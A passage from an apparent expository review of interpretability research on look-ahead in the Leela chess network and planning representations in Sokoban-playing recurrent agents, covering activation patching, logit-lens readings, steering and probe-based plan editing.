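The words in the last column rank the three patterns at a given depth. At the seventh move, even a "strong" effect is small in absolute terms, and the first two patterns have about the same effect. The ranking also holds only partly for earlier moves in longer lines. For example, patching the third move's square does about equal damage in 12223, 12334 and 11223 puzzles, although going by the table, the three results should differ.

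The ranking is a hypothesis that Cruz formed from the same plots that support it, and Cruz does not explain why ACC should be weakest. One untested explanation is that the last square in an ACC line belongs to both the opponent's move and the player's. Patching it may hide both the opponent's reply and the player's answer to it, and the two effects on the first move could partly cancel out.

### One head, several depths

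L12H12 follows a similar rule. Jenner and colleagues had removed its attention weights between the squares of the third and first moves, and Cruz repeated the test on particular pairs of squares in the longer lines. In 11223 puzzles the AAC pattern occurs twice, at moves 1–3 and again at moves 3–5, and the later occurrence tends to dominate. In these puzzles the head carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. In a few types of seven-move puzzle, including 1123334, it has a small effect on the path from the seventh move's square to the first's. It carries no information from the last square of an ACC pattern.

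The rule has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, it predicts that the head mainly carries information from the fifth move, but the head carries it from the third. In 12344 puzzles, it predicts some effect from the third move to the first, but Cruz found none. For two of the seven-move types, the ablations don't show which squares the head connects.

Cruz also found that removing L12H12's weight from the third move to the first did more damage in 112 puzzles that end in checkmate than in those that don't. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, also carries information from the third move's square to the first's, but mainly in five-move puzzles that don't end in mate. It matters more than L12H12 in lines such as 11231, where the fifth move returns to the first square, and it matters little in three-move puzzles. L13H3, one layer later, makes a smaller contribution of the same kind in lines such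 as 11223 and 11233.

The same arrangement of squares triggers L12H12 at moves 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, which can support the idea that the head uses one reusable mechanism. There would be no reason to expect this if it had learned a separate rule for each depth. A mechanism that applies to any three consecutive moves would explain the results simply, and it might extend to positions unlike those in training.

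This reuse is limited because each head operates only once as the position passes through the network. L12H12 therefore cannot carry information from the fifth move to the third and then carry the result to the first. It makes all its transfers in parallel, using whatever earlier layers have placed on those squares. L13H3 could in principle complete such a chain, since it comes one layer later and connects the third move's square to the first's in 11223 puzzles. Cruz ablated the heads separately, which does not show whether they work in sequence.

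These results could also come from a learned pattern. The experimenter takes the labels "third move" and "fifth move" from the puzzle's known solution, and the head need not represent the order of the moves. It might have learned to connect a square where a capture is likely with a square from which another piece can then attack the king. This pattern would look the same whether the attack came on the third move or the fifth, and it would naturally be more active in mating attacks.

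Some positions that Cruz constructed by hand fit this reading. Each had two first moves that lead to mate on the third move, with both lines of type 112. In one position, Leela chose neither mate. L12H12 still connected mainly the future squares of the two mating lines, but weakly. When Cruz changed the position to make some competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mates and the connections became much stronger. The head can therefore be active for a line that Leela doesn't play. One would expect this of a component that detects mating patterns, but also of one that contributes to a decision that other parts of the network can outweigh.

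Cruz says the study cannot definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. One follow-up Cruz proposes, testing the network on versions of chess with slightly different rules, would help. A pattern tied to the usual geometry of attacks should mislead the network in these games, while a mechanism that works out consequences might adapt if the network could take in the new rule.

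### Two lines in the same position

To find out whether Leela represents more than one line, Cruz needed positions where it hesitates between two first moves and where each has a predictable continuation. The search began with the whole Lichess database of 4,062,423 puzzles and went as follows:

1. The solution has exactly three moves and doesn't end in mate, because mating lines seemed to involve different mechanisms.
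2. Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. One of them is the correct move.
3. After either first move, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one third move at least 70%.
4. The first and third moves of the two lines have four different target squares, and none of the replies lands on a third move's square.
5. The weak network gives the correct first move no more than 5% and the expected reply at least 70%.
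6. A slightly altered board exists on which both first moves remain legal but become much less attractive to Leela.

The last condition keeps the comparison fair, because patching from an altered board that spoiled only one line would favour the other line for a trivial reason. These conditions left the 609 puzzles.

Cruz patched one square at a time and measured the log odds of both lines' first moves. Patching the target square of either line's first move consistently made the other line's first move more likely. The architecture makes this expected, since the policy head uses a move's target square to score that move. Patching the target square of either line's third move also often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This result is more informative because neither third-move square directly enters the score of either first move, so Leela must have carried information from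 both lines into those scores within a single pass.

The published results cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, a total of 267 of the 609. Cruz plots the mean effect for each group with an uncertainty band, but does not give the means as numbers or say what share of puzzles show the third-move effect. The effects vary between groups and are largest in those where L12H12 is most active. They are smaller than in puzzles with one line, which Cruz attributes largely to Leela dividing its probability between two moves. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, the two first moves had noticeably different probabilities, so they were often only roughly tied.

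A's odds can rise even if Leela scores the two lines completely separately and compares them only at its final step. The policy head converts scores into probabilities that add up to one, so anything that lowers B's score makes A more probable. Suppose A and B each have 40% and all other moves share 20%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and changes no other score, B falls to about 20% and A rises to about 54%, an increase of 0.55 in A's log odds. Cruz's ablations of L12H12 are consistent with separate scoring, because in these puzzles the head carried information from the third move to the first within each line but no significant information between lines. In the hand-built mating positions, however, it also connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other.

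Jenner described to Filan an informal test that used Leela's estimate of who is winning instead of its move probabilities. In a few positions with two ways to begin a mating sequence, intervening on one left the estimate high, while intervening on both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner compared this to a logical "or", or to taking a maximum. The result is interesting because this measure avoids the problem of probabilities adding up to one, but his team had no easy way to find many such positions automatically. Cruz had the same difficulty, since none of the roughly four million Lichess puzzles seemed to contain two first moves of type 112 that both force mate on the third move.

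The two-line experiment uses only near-ties, which also limits what it can show. In a near-tie, a small disturbance can change which move comes first, so Cruz's observation that Leela often switches to the other line does not imply a large effect. The experiment does not cover positions where Leela strongly prefers one move and may not represent a second line at all. It also leaves out mating lines, positions with three or more serious candidates, and moves that look promising at first but that Leela rejects because of a later reply. Those rejected moves are especially important for determining whether Leela evaluates both lines or only represents them.

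Lichess puzzles have only one winning first move. Leela rates two first moves as equally good in these 609 positions, so it divides its probability between the right move and a wrong one.

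## Chess problems that Leela misjudges or solves and then drops

The look-ahead experiments do not show how much of Leela's play depends on information about later moves. One way to investigate this is to compare the move Leela picks with its value head's estimate of who is winning. That estimate should be an almost certain win if Leela gives up its queen because it has found a forced mate, but may be much less certain if it does so because such sacrifices often work against an exposed king.

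### Composed problems with one winning move

In the LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the pseudonymous p.b. (2024) made this comparison on human-composed problems. Composers usually try to make the first move hard to guess, and their positions differ from those in ordinary games, so patterns learned from games should help less than on Lichess puzzles.

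The problems came from the website of Schwalbe, the German chess composition association. Many of the 193,704 that p.b. downloaded used invented rules. Removing these and checking the solutions with the chess engine Stockfish left 54,424. In many of those, White is so far ahead that several moves win, and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training did not require. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten turns. A mate in two ends on White's second turn, so it lasts three moves, counting Black's reply.

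Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems, which is far better than chance, since a position usually offers dozens of legal moves. But it solved the longer mates more often, the opposite of what calculation would produce. A human solver or an engine that searches has to examine more lines to find a longer mate and has more opportunities to overlook a defence, so accuracy should fall as the mates get longer. According to p.b., Leela probably did worse on short problems because their first moves are more surprising, since the composer has fewer later moves in which to show off an idea.

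The value head's estimates are also hard to reconcile with calculation. A player who has found a forced mate knows the position is won, however bad it looked before. Leela's predicted chance of winning averaged about 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% on those it missed. Even this small gap may reflect differences between the positions, since Leela might find the first move more often when White already looks better. The estimates also depended strongly on material, and their average fell to zero when White was far behind, even in problems where Leela had picked the winning move.

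From this, p.b. concludes that Leela recognises patterns that span several moves and doesn't work through the moves themselves. Such a pattern might include a rook's need to reach a certain square later. The difference matters for generalisation, because an algorithm can handle unfamiliar positions, while a network that relies on patterns has to be trained on many versions of each pattern. In the post, p.b. accepts that Leela may combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but rules out deliberate calculation as the source of a substantial part of its success at solving puzzles or predicting results.

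### Finding the right move for the wrong reason

Erik Jenner replied in the comments that many of these problems are probably too hard for Leela. It may get the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural for reasons unrelated to why it wins. If so, the value head's low estimates would be expected, and they provide little evidence about positions within Leela's ability. His team had filtered problems with the weak network partly to avoid such cases.

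A filter of that kind would have made the composed problems more informative. The author had considered one, but expected critics to object that it selects the puzzles that networks are bad at. That objection is reasonable for a test of how well Leela solves puzzles, but it matters less for the comparison with the value head, which needs only problems where a correct first move is good evidence that Leela has found the key idea.

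The result on long mates is also weaker evidence against Jenner's claim than it may seem, because a network that looks ahead to the third move will not reach the end of a mate in eight and may still pick the first move for other reasons. The mates in two are a better test because they end on the third move, which is as far as the look-ahead extends in most of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles. Leela's estimate was no higher on these than on longer mates, which is probably the post's strongest evidence against the view that look-ahead works reliably in unfamiliar positions.

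Jenner and the post's author disagreed less than the post's title suggests. Jenner objected to "ruling out" a substantial role for calculation based on one unusual set of problems. But he thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The author suggested retraining Leela on help mates, in which both sides cooperate to reach mate, but Jenner could not think of an experiment for which the two of them would clearly predict different results.

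### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same question by examining Leela's internal activations. They used the logit lens, which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It applies the network's output head to the activations after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. For Leela, this gives a probability for every legal move.

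In many transformers one can simply skip the remaining layers, because each layer adds its result to a running total. Leela also rescales that total after every addition, and later layers expect the rescaled numbers. If h is the set of vectors for the 64 squares, layer ℓ computes

u = LayerNorm(2.34 · h_{ℓ−1} + Attention(h_{ℓ−1}))

h_ℓ = LayerNorm(2.34 · u + FeedForward(u))

The attention step moves information between squares, and the feed-forward step processes each square separately. To read the network after layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set the outputs of both steps to zero in every later layer but kept the rescaling. They also removed the constant offsets that the later rescaling steps add, then passed all 64 vectors to the policy head. Keeping the offsets changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

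Other versions of the lens train a small translator between the middle layers and the output. Sandmann and colleagues avoided this because such a translator learns to reproduce the network's final answer, which would tend to remove the cases they were looking for, where a middle layer disagrees with that answer.

The policy head learned to read only the last layer, so its output on earlier layers could have been meaningless. To check, the researchers had the readings from different layers play chess against one another. Leela's layers are numbered from 0 to 14. The reading after layer 5 had an Elo rating of 993, compared with 1082 after layer 10, 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The readings therefore contain information about good moves, but for most of the network they play at the level of a weak amateur.

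The top-ranked move also changes a good deal from layer to layer. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the sacrifice ranks first after layers 6 to 8. A losing queen check then leads for two layers, the sacrifice returns after layer 11, a losing rook move leads after layer 12, and the sacrifice leads again from layer 13 onwards. A correct move ranking first after one middle layer is therefore weak evidence that Leela has solved the puzzle.

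### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They compared 8,648 forgotten puzzles with the 23,601 that Leela solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier correct moves had been played, so Leela could finish the combination once the first move was made.

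These experiments used the original Leela network, but forgotten puzzles also occur in Jenner and colleagues' fine-tuned version and in four other Leela networks of different sizes.

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. Every other move loses. The lens gives these probabilities:

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
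|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1, check (mates in two) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes on h2, check (loses) | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 (loses) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 (loses) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

After layer 0, when hardly any calculation can have taken place, the lens already gives the winning capture a probability of 46%. It also gives a losing capture 24%, which suggests a crude preference for captures and checks. Layer 12 raises the winning capture, which leads to mate, to 88% and reduces the losing one to 3%. This layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. The last two layers then shift probability towards quiet retreats, and Leela plays one of them.

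Forgotten solutions usually begin with a forcing move. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% of these puzzles and a capture in 77.9% (many are both), but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. In a broader collection of 10,000 puzzles not filtered with the weak network, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, about half of those on the third move.

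In most forgotten puzzles, the correct move loses its lead in the network's last step. It ranks first in 43.7% of these puzzles after layer 13 and in 63.4% after the attention step of layer 14. Only a feed-forward step remains after that, and it cannot bring in information from other squares.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

A middle layer could favour the right move simply because it favours checks and captures, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, Leela still gives the correct move some probability, which an intervention can reduce.

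The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the third move's target square lowered the correct move's log odds further than 95% of patches on random squares did. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could use, 85.9% met this standard. About 5% would meet it if the third move's target square were no different from a random one.

One attention weight in head L12H12 connects the third move's square to the first's. Removing it cost the correct move more than 1.5 in log odds in over a tenth of the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of the puzzles, removing it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen example, removing it reduced the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

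On the forgotten puzzles, probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues gave the probe the target square of the correct first move for the forgotten puzzles, because Leela's own choice would have been wrong. The 79% therefore measures how well one can decode the third move when one already knows the correct first move. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

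None of this shows that the middle layer needed look-ahead to rank the correct move first, so the researchers tested this on 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move led after layer 13. They removed the weight in L12H12 and read the lens at layer 13 again. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they instead removed the other 4,095 weights and 5.8% when they removed only the strongest of those. L13H3, a head in the next layer, partly duplicates the connection. Removing the matching weight in both heads raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a comparable control.

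Sandmann and colleagues point out that these figures are lower bounds, because information about the third move may reach the first by other routes. But many of the leads were narrow. The correct move's median probability at this point was 39%, so a modest disturbance could change the order. Look-ahead probably decided the intermediate preference in a large minority of these puzzles. In the others, it may have been one influence among several, or the move may have led for simpler reasons. Sandmann and colleagues go further, writing that Leela "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it".

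### The value head one move later

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head estimates a higher chance of winning for the player after the correct move than after the move Leela prefers. In the queen example, it estimates Black's chance of winning at 99.8% after the capture on f1 and 0.3% after the retreat to c8.

At first sight this looks like a contradiction inside the network. But the value head makes these estimates on different inputs. The experimenters play each move on the board, run the network again on the new position and compare the results. They have performed one step of look-ahead for Leela, and the position after the first move of a combination is easier to judge than the position before it. On the original position the two heads agree. In the queen example the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning there, and across all forgotten puzzles the averages are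 as follows:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

Leela's average predicted winning chances differ by 41 percentage points between solved and forgotten Lichess puzzles, compared with about 10 points between solved and unsolved composed mates. In the dispute over the composed problems, this supports Jenner's view that Leela's moves and estimates agree more closely on puzzles where the right move is good evidence of understanding. The comparison isn't exact, since the Lichess positions come from real games and the forgotten puzzles are only some of those that Leela misses.

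Even on solved puzzles, though, the average is far below certainty. Sandmann and colleagues explain this with the Bellman equation, a standard relation in reinforcement learning. The value V of a position s should equal the average value of the positions that can follow it, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each move m:

V(s) = Σ_m π(m | s) · V(s → m)

Here π(m | s) is the policy head's probability for move m in position s, and s → m is the position after that move. On the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head outputs directly. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, to which Leela still assigns an average probability of 16.9%.

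The same relation affects how to interpret the 40% on composed mates. Suppose Leela gives the mating move a probability of 45%, would rate the position after it as a 90% win, and would give the alternatives no chance of winning. Its estimate for the original position should then be 0.45 × 0.90, or about 41%, even though its rating of the mating line is almost correct. A low estimate on a solved problem can therefore come from Leela dividing its probability among several moves. The result is still incompatible with reliable calculation, since a player who had calculated the mate would be sure which move to play.

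Like the policy head, the value head takes its input from the last layer. Its low estimates on forgotten puzzles are therefore computed after Leela has demoted the correct move, so they do not show whether layer 12 represented the position as winning.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves. This is usually sensible in chess, but it is the wrong instinct when the only winning move is a sacrifice. To measure it, they used terms from the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. Each term c gives a position a score for something like the safety of the king. The researchers calculated how much each legal move would change the score, then averaged the changes using the probabilities from a given layer:

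Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s → m) − c(s)]

A high value means the layer favours moves that improve c. On 10,000 positions from games between computers, early and middle layers favoured creating threats and exposing the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tested whether this shift causes the forgetting, using a method called activation steering. They calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would alter the full network's preference for a concept, and averaged the answer over the same kind of positions and all 64 squares. This gives a single direction v of 768 numbers, which they scaled and added at every square:

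h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · v

The strength α ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, with negative values weakening the preference. The best setting was α = −0.5 at layer 13 for the concept of opponent threats, which weakened Leela's preference for reducing them. This raised the share of the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 that were also in the other collection.

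Several controls support the result. The researchers had tried many combinations of concept, layer and strength, and the best of many attempts will look good partly by chance. To account for this, they chose the setting on a random half of the 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this 200 times. The share solved was still 92.3%. They selected a concept related to safety every time, and opponent threats at layer 13 in 180 of the repetitions. Fifty random directions, with strengths chosen in the same way, did much worse.

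A more serious worry is that the direction might simply make Leela more likely to play captures, checks and sacrifices. The first move of the solution is at least one of these in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that the better a concept distinguishes such moves from the other candidates, the better it tends to steer Leela (correlation 0.45). All four safety concepts, including opponent threats, steered better than this relation predicts, though the safety of the player's own king did so only slightly. A general bias toward forcing moves therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

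The side effects support the same conclusion. With steering, Leela solved 519 of the 10,000 puzzles that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in this collection and also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These rates imply that about 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles. The other 240 or so, nearly half, were puzzles in which the lens had found no solution to restore. Aggression works more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so steering would not necessarily make Leela a better chess player.

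Steering early in the network, at layer 2, towards exposing the opponent's king worked almost as well, although it lost 186 puzzles. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovered, the correct move's probability changed little from its usual course through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds arose in the final layer, which lowered the correct move's odds in only 32% of these puzzles. Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the final layer's preference for other moves, and less by helping Leela find a better solution earlier. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified how the network implements that preference.

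### Is the final layer wrong?

Leela's policy head learns to match the visit counts of a search, so a final answer that looks wrong might be the one it was trained to give. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, training would have favored the solution in nearly all of them.

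The final layer still improves the network's play overall, even on these tactical puzzles. Its preference against sacrifices corrects many hasty ones but also suppresses some sound ones. On the forgotten puzzles, a policy read after layer 13 gets about 3,800 first moves right that the full network gets wrong, but on the solved puzzles it gets about 5,500 wrong that the full network gets right.

Sandmann and colleagues' word "override" may therefore suggest too sharp a division between an algorithm that finds the correct move and a bias that rejects it. The final scores may combine several influences, with look-ahead raising the correct move's score and a preference for safety lowering it by more. Either way, information about a later move can affect the first move's probability even when Leela plays something else. We therefore can't predict what a network will do just from finding look-ahead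 in it, or conclude from a wrong move that look-ahead was absent.

Leela's external search usually corrects the mistake. With a limit of eight evaluated positions, it plays the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This rises to 92.0% with 128 positions and 99.1% with 2,048. Unlike a single pass through the network, the search evaluates the position after the correct move and can use the result to choose its move.

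## Decoding and editing the plan of a Sokoban agent

Unlike Leela, a DRC agent can use thinking steps, so experimenters can check whether extra time makes it play better. Guez, Mirza and colleagues ran this test on the first DRC agents in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They kept five trained agents still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. On 5,000 levels of medium difficulty, the extra steps improved the agents' performance by about 5%. A plain LSTM, whose memory is a single list of numbers instead of a grid, showed no such gain.

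### What thinking time shows

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, whatever happens inside the agent. They looked for agents that cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from relatively little data and improve when they have more time. Their reason was that someone could train a network to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly, and it is not obvious that a definition of planning should exclude that network because of its mechanism. But we can't tell from their tests whether an agent's activations represent later actions.

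The gain from waiting has other possible explanations. At the start of a level, the agent's memory contains nothing about the new board, and information needs several ticks to spread across the board. Even an agent that moved by rules of thumb might therefore do better after taking in the whole layout. The comparison with the plain LSTM shows that waiting doesn't help every recurrent network, but plain LSTMs were much weaker at Sokoban in general, so they may have lacked more than the ability to plan.

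Taufeeque and colleagues studied which levels benefit from extra thinking time. In their agent, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly again beyond 16 steps. The levels that the agent solved only with more thinking tended to have longer optimal solutions. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time. Extra time mostly helps by preventing greedy pushes that earn a point at once but leave the level unsolvable.

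One would expect that pattern from a planner, though it doesn't match every planner. Taufeeque and colleagues also ran A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the most promising sequence of moves next. The number of positions A* had to examine in a level was at best weakly related to the number of thinking steps the agent needed. If the agent searches, the levels that are hard for it are probably different from those that are hard for A*.

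### Pacing before the first push

The FAR.AI agent sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues think that training encouraged this, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1 points. A four-step circle loses 0.4 points, while finishing the level adds ten, so a short delay can raise the agent's average score if it sometimes prevents a push that would make the level unsolvable.

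They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. To test whether the agent was cycling to gain time to think, they gave it that time in other ways. Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another experiment, they held the agent still just as it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for at least 30 steps, the median solution length in the training set.

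The researchers also trained new agents that could choose to do nothing for a turn, with a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1. When the penalty was smaller, the agents waited more, but the total number of steps spent waiting or moving in cycles stayed about the same. Because the agents replaced walking with waiting, this is good evidence that most cycles serve to delay the next push, though a few are probably accidental.

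To see what the agent does during cycles, the researchers used a probe for the directions of future box pushes and compared steps inside cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at the comparison steps. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The agent therefore tends to cycle when its decodable plan is poor, and the plan improves while it cycles. The faster improvement during cycles is weaker evidence than the lower starting score, because a plan that begins worse has more room to improve.

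The agent does not seem to have a clear internal representation of pacing. A linear probe for whether it was in a cycle had an F1 of 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. Pacing may therefore come from something simple, such as a tendency not to push any box until the directions around it have stopped changing, but nobody has tested this.

### Reading box moves 50 steps in advance

Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe that reads 192 activations at each square, 64 from each of the three layers. It predicts which way a box will next move off that square, if any box will. They trained and tested it on hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of every episode because the plan is still forming then. Its F1 score was 86.4%.

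They also checked how early the prediction becomes correct. Fifty steps before a box moved, the probe already gave the right direction for at least 90% of moves. Unlike the F1 score, this figure does not count predicted pushes that never happened. It also measures only whether the probe predicts where and in which direction a box will move, not when. The agent may have the whole route in memory without recording when it will reach each square.

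To test whether the agent uses this information, the researchers edited the activations. If h is the list of activations at a square and p is the probe's list of weights for "up", the probe's score for "up" is h · p. They changed h by the smallest amount that lifts this score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Multiplying h′ by p gives a score of exactly α, unless the score was already higher, in which case nothing changes. The researchers also set the scores of the other answers to zero, then checked whether the box moved up.

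The edit succeeded in 49.3% of about 24,000 cases. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box somewhere it could no longer be of use, such as against a wall that it would later have to leave. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock, which gave a rate of 82.5%. However, three independent attempts that each succeed 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success in 87% of cases, so the 49.3% average is the better summary. It shows that the decoded direction influences the agent, but that editing one square often isn't enough to control it.

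When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually dropped an inferior plan and returned to a better one. They suggest that the activations at other squares still contained the old plan and contradicted the edit. This is plausible because they edited only the box's current square.

A similar probe for the agent's own movements had an F1 of 72.3%, but edits based on it worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when any of the alternatives counted. The boxes' routes seem to drive this agent's behaviour, and its own steps mostly follow from them.

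### Two concepts on a small board

Bush and colleagues had arrived at nearly the same probes for the Cambridge agent. They reasoned that what happens on a Sokoban square depends on its neighbours, so an agent that plans might store its plan square by square. They proposed two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept takes the value "never" if the agent will not make that move again.

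Take a walled board of three squares by three, with columns a to c from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from bottom to top. The agent stands on a2, a box stands on b2 and the target is c1. The quickest solution takes four moves. The agent steps right and pushes the box to c2. It then walks up to b3, right to c3, and down onto c2, which pushes the box to c1. At the start, the two concepts have these values:

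| Square | Contents | Agent next enters from | Next box leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | Agent | Never | Never |
| b2 | Box | The left | To the right |
| b3 | Empty | Below | Never |
| c3 | Empty | The left | Never |
| c2 | Empty | Above | Downwards |
| c1 | Target | Never | Never |

The other three squares have "never" for both. After the first move, both values for b2 also change to "never", because the agent won't enter that square again and no other box will cross it.

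If a probe recovers these values for the whole board, one can draw them as arrows and follow the route of the agent or the box. Each square can hold only one arrow per concept, so the map is incomplete when a route crosses itself. The map also doesn't show when each move will happen. To test whether the agent stores this timing as well, Bush and colleagues trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 parameters but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so the agent seems to store its plan as a map of directions rather than an ordered list of actions.

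### How well the probes work

The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Most squares of a board will never see another push, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. For this reason they used macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five answers and gives the rare ones the same weight as "never". The averages of their published scores are:

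| Concept and size of probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction of entry, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Box's direction of exit, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Agent's direction of entry, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction of exit, 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

On the raw board, the single-square probe gets most of its score from the "never" class. For both concepts, it scores zero on up, down and left, and 0.23 to 0.31 on right. Probes on the activations also outscore the fairer 3 × 3 baseline by more than 0.4 in every comparison.

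Widening the probe adds little when it reads the agent's activations, so most of the information about a square is in the matching cell. The scores also differ little between layers, which Bush and colleagues take as a sign that every layer refines the same plan.

The box's route is easier to decode than the agent's. In the examples the researchers drew, plans for the agent's path also contained more mistakes, typically a few wrong arrows where it was walking without pushing a box. The researchers suspect that the agent first connects boxes to targets and then fills in its own movements. The editing experiments on the FAR.AI agent are consistent with this.

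### Fifteen extra ticks

A high probe score after the last tick shows that the plan is present, but not how it formed. To find out, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after each of the fifteen ticks. They compared each decoded plan with what the agent later did. The probe scores for both concepts rose over these ticks in all three layers.

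Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their agent, where the chains of arrows starting at the boxes also grew longer. The extra time therefore changes the representation that the probes decode, not just some other part of the network. But the score measures how closely the decoded plan matches the agent's later behaviour, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the plan improved. The score would rise in any process that settles gradually on a course of action.

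A set of specially built levels provides more direct evidence of what the agent uses the time for. In these levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target would seal off a corridor with another box and target at the far end, so the agent has to push the first box out of the way instead. Bush and colleagues tested 80 levels for each corridor length. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was two squares long, two steps when it was ten squares long, and three when it was 14.

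The delay fits better with a process that works its way along the corridor than with information about the far box taking longer to arrive. The filters in each layer reach one square in every direction, so three layers at three ticks can carry information nine squares in a single step. No two squares on the board are more than seven apart, even in a 14-square corridor, which has to bend to fit. If the agent needed only to register that a box was there, one step should be enough. The decoded plans show the agent working along the corridor in five examples with the longest corridor. A path grew backwards from the far end until it reached the entrance, and then the agent's first move changed.

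### Replacing a blocked route

Plans decoded from the early ticks often contain a route that wouldn't work. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent's first plan takes the upper left box by the shortest route, down through a corridor to the middle target. But the box would have to turn right inside the corridor, and the agent could never get to its left side to push it. The box would also cut the agent off from another box and target. Within the first two steps, before the agent makes any of these pushes, the decoded arrows through the corridor disappear and a longer route around it replaces them.

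In other levels, the early plan sends two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes can reach only that target, and after a few ticks the arrows for the other box lead elsewhere. The FAR.AI agent doesn't always resolve such conflicts. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on one target.

The researchers at Cambridge also changed the board during play. After the first step, they added a wall across the route that the agent had planned for a box. In all five examples they present, a new route formed around the wall over the next few steps. In another test, they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route while the old one still worked. The plan switched to the shorter route in three of five examples and stayed the same in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them.

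The agent must detect an obstacle to repair a broken route, but switching to a better route when the old one still works requires something closer to comparing the two. The examples of such switching are less consistent.

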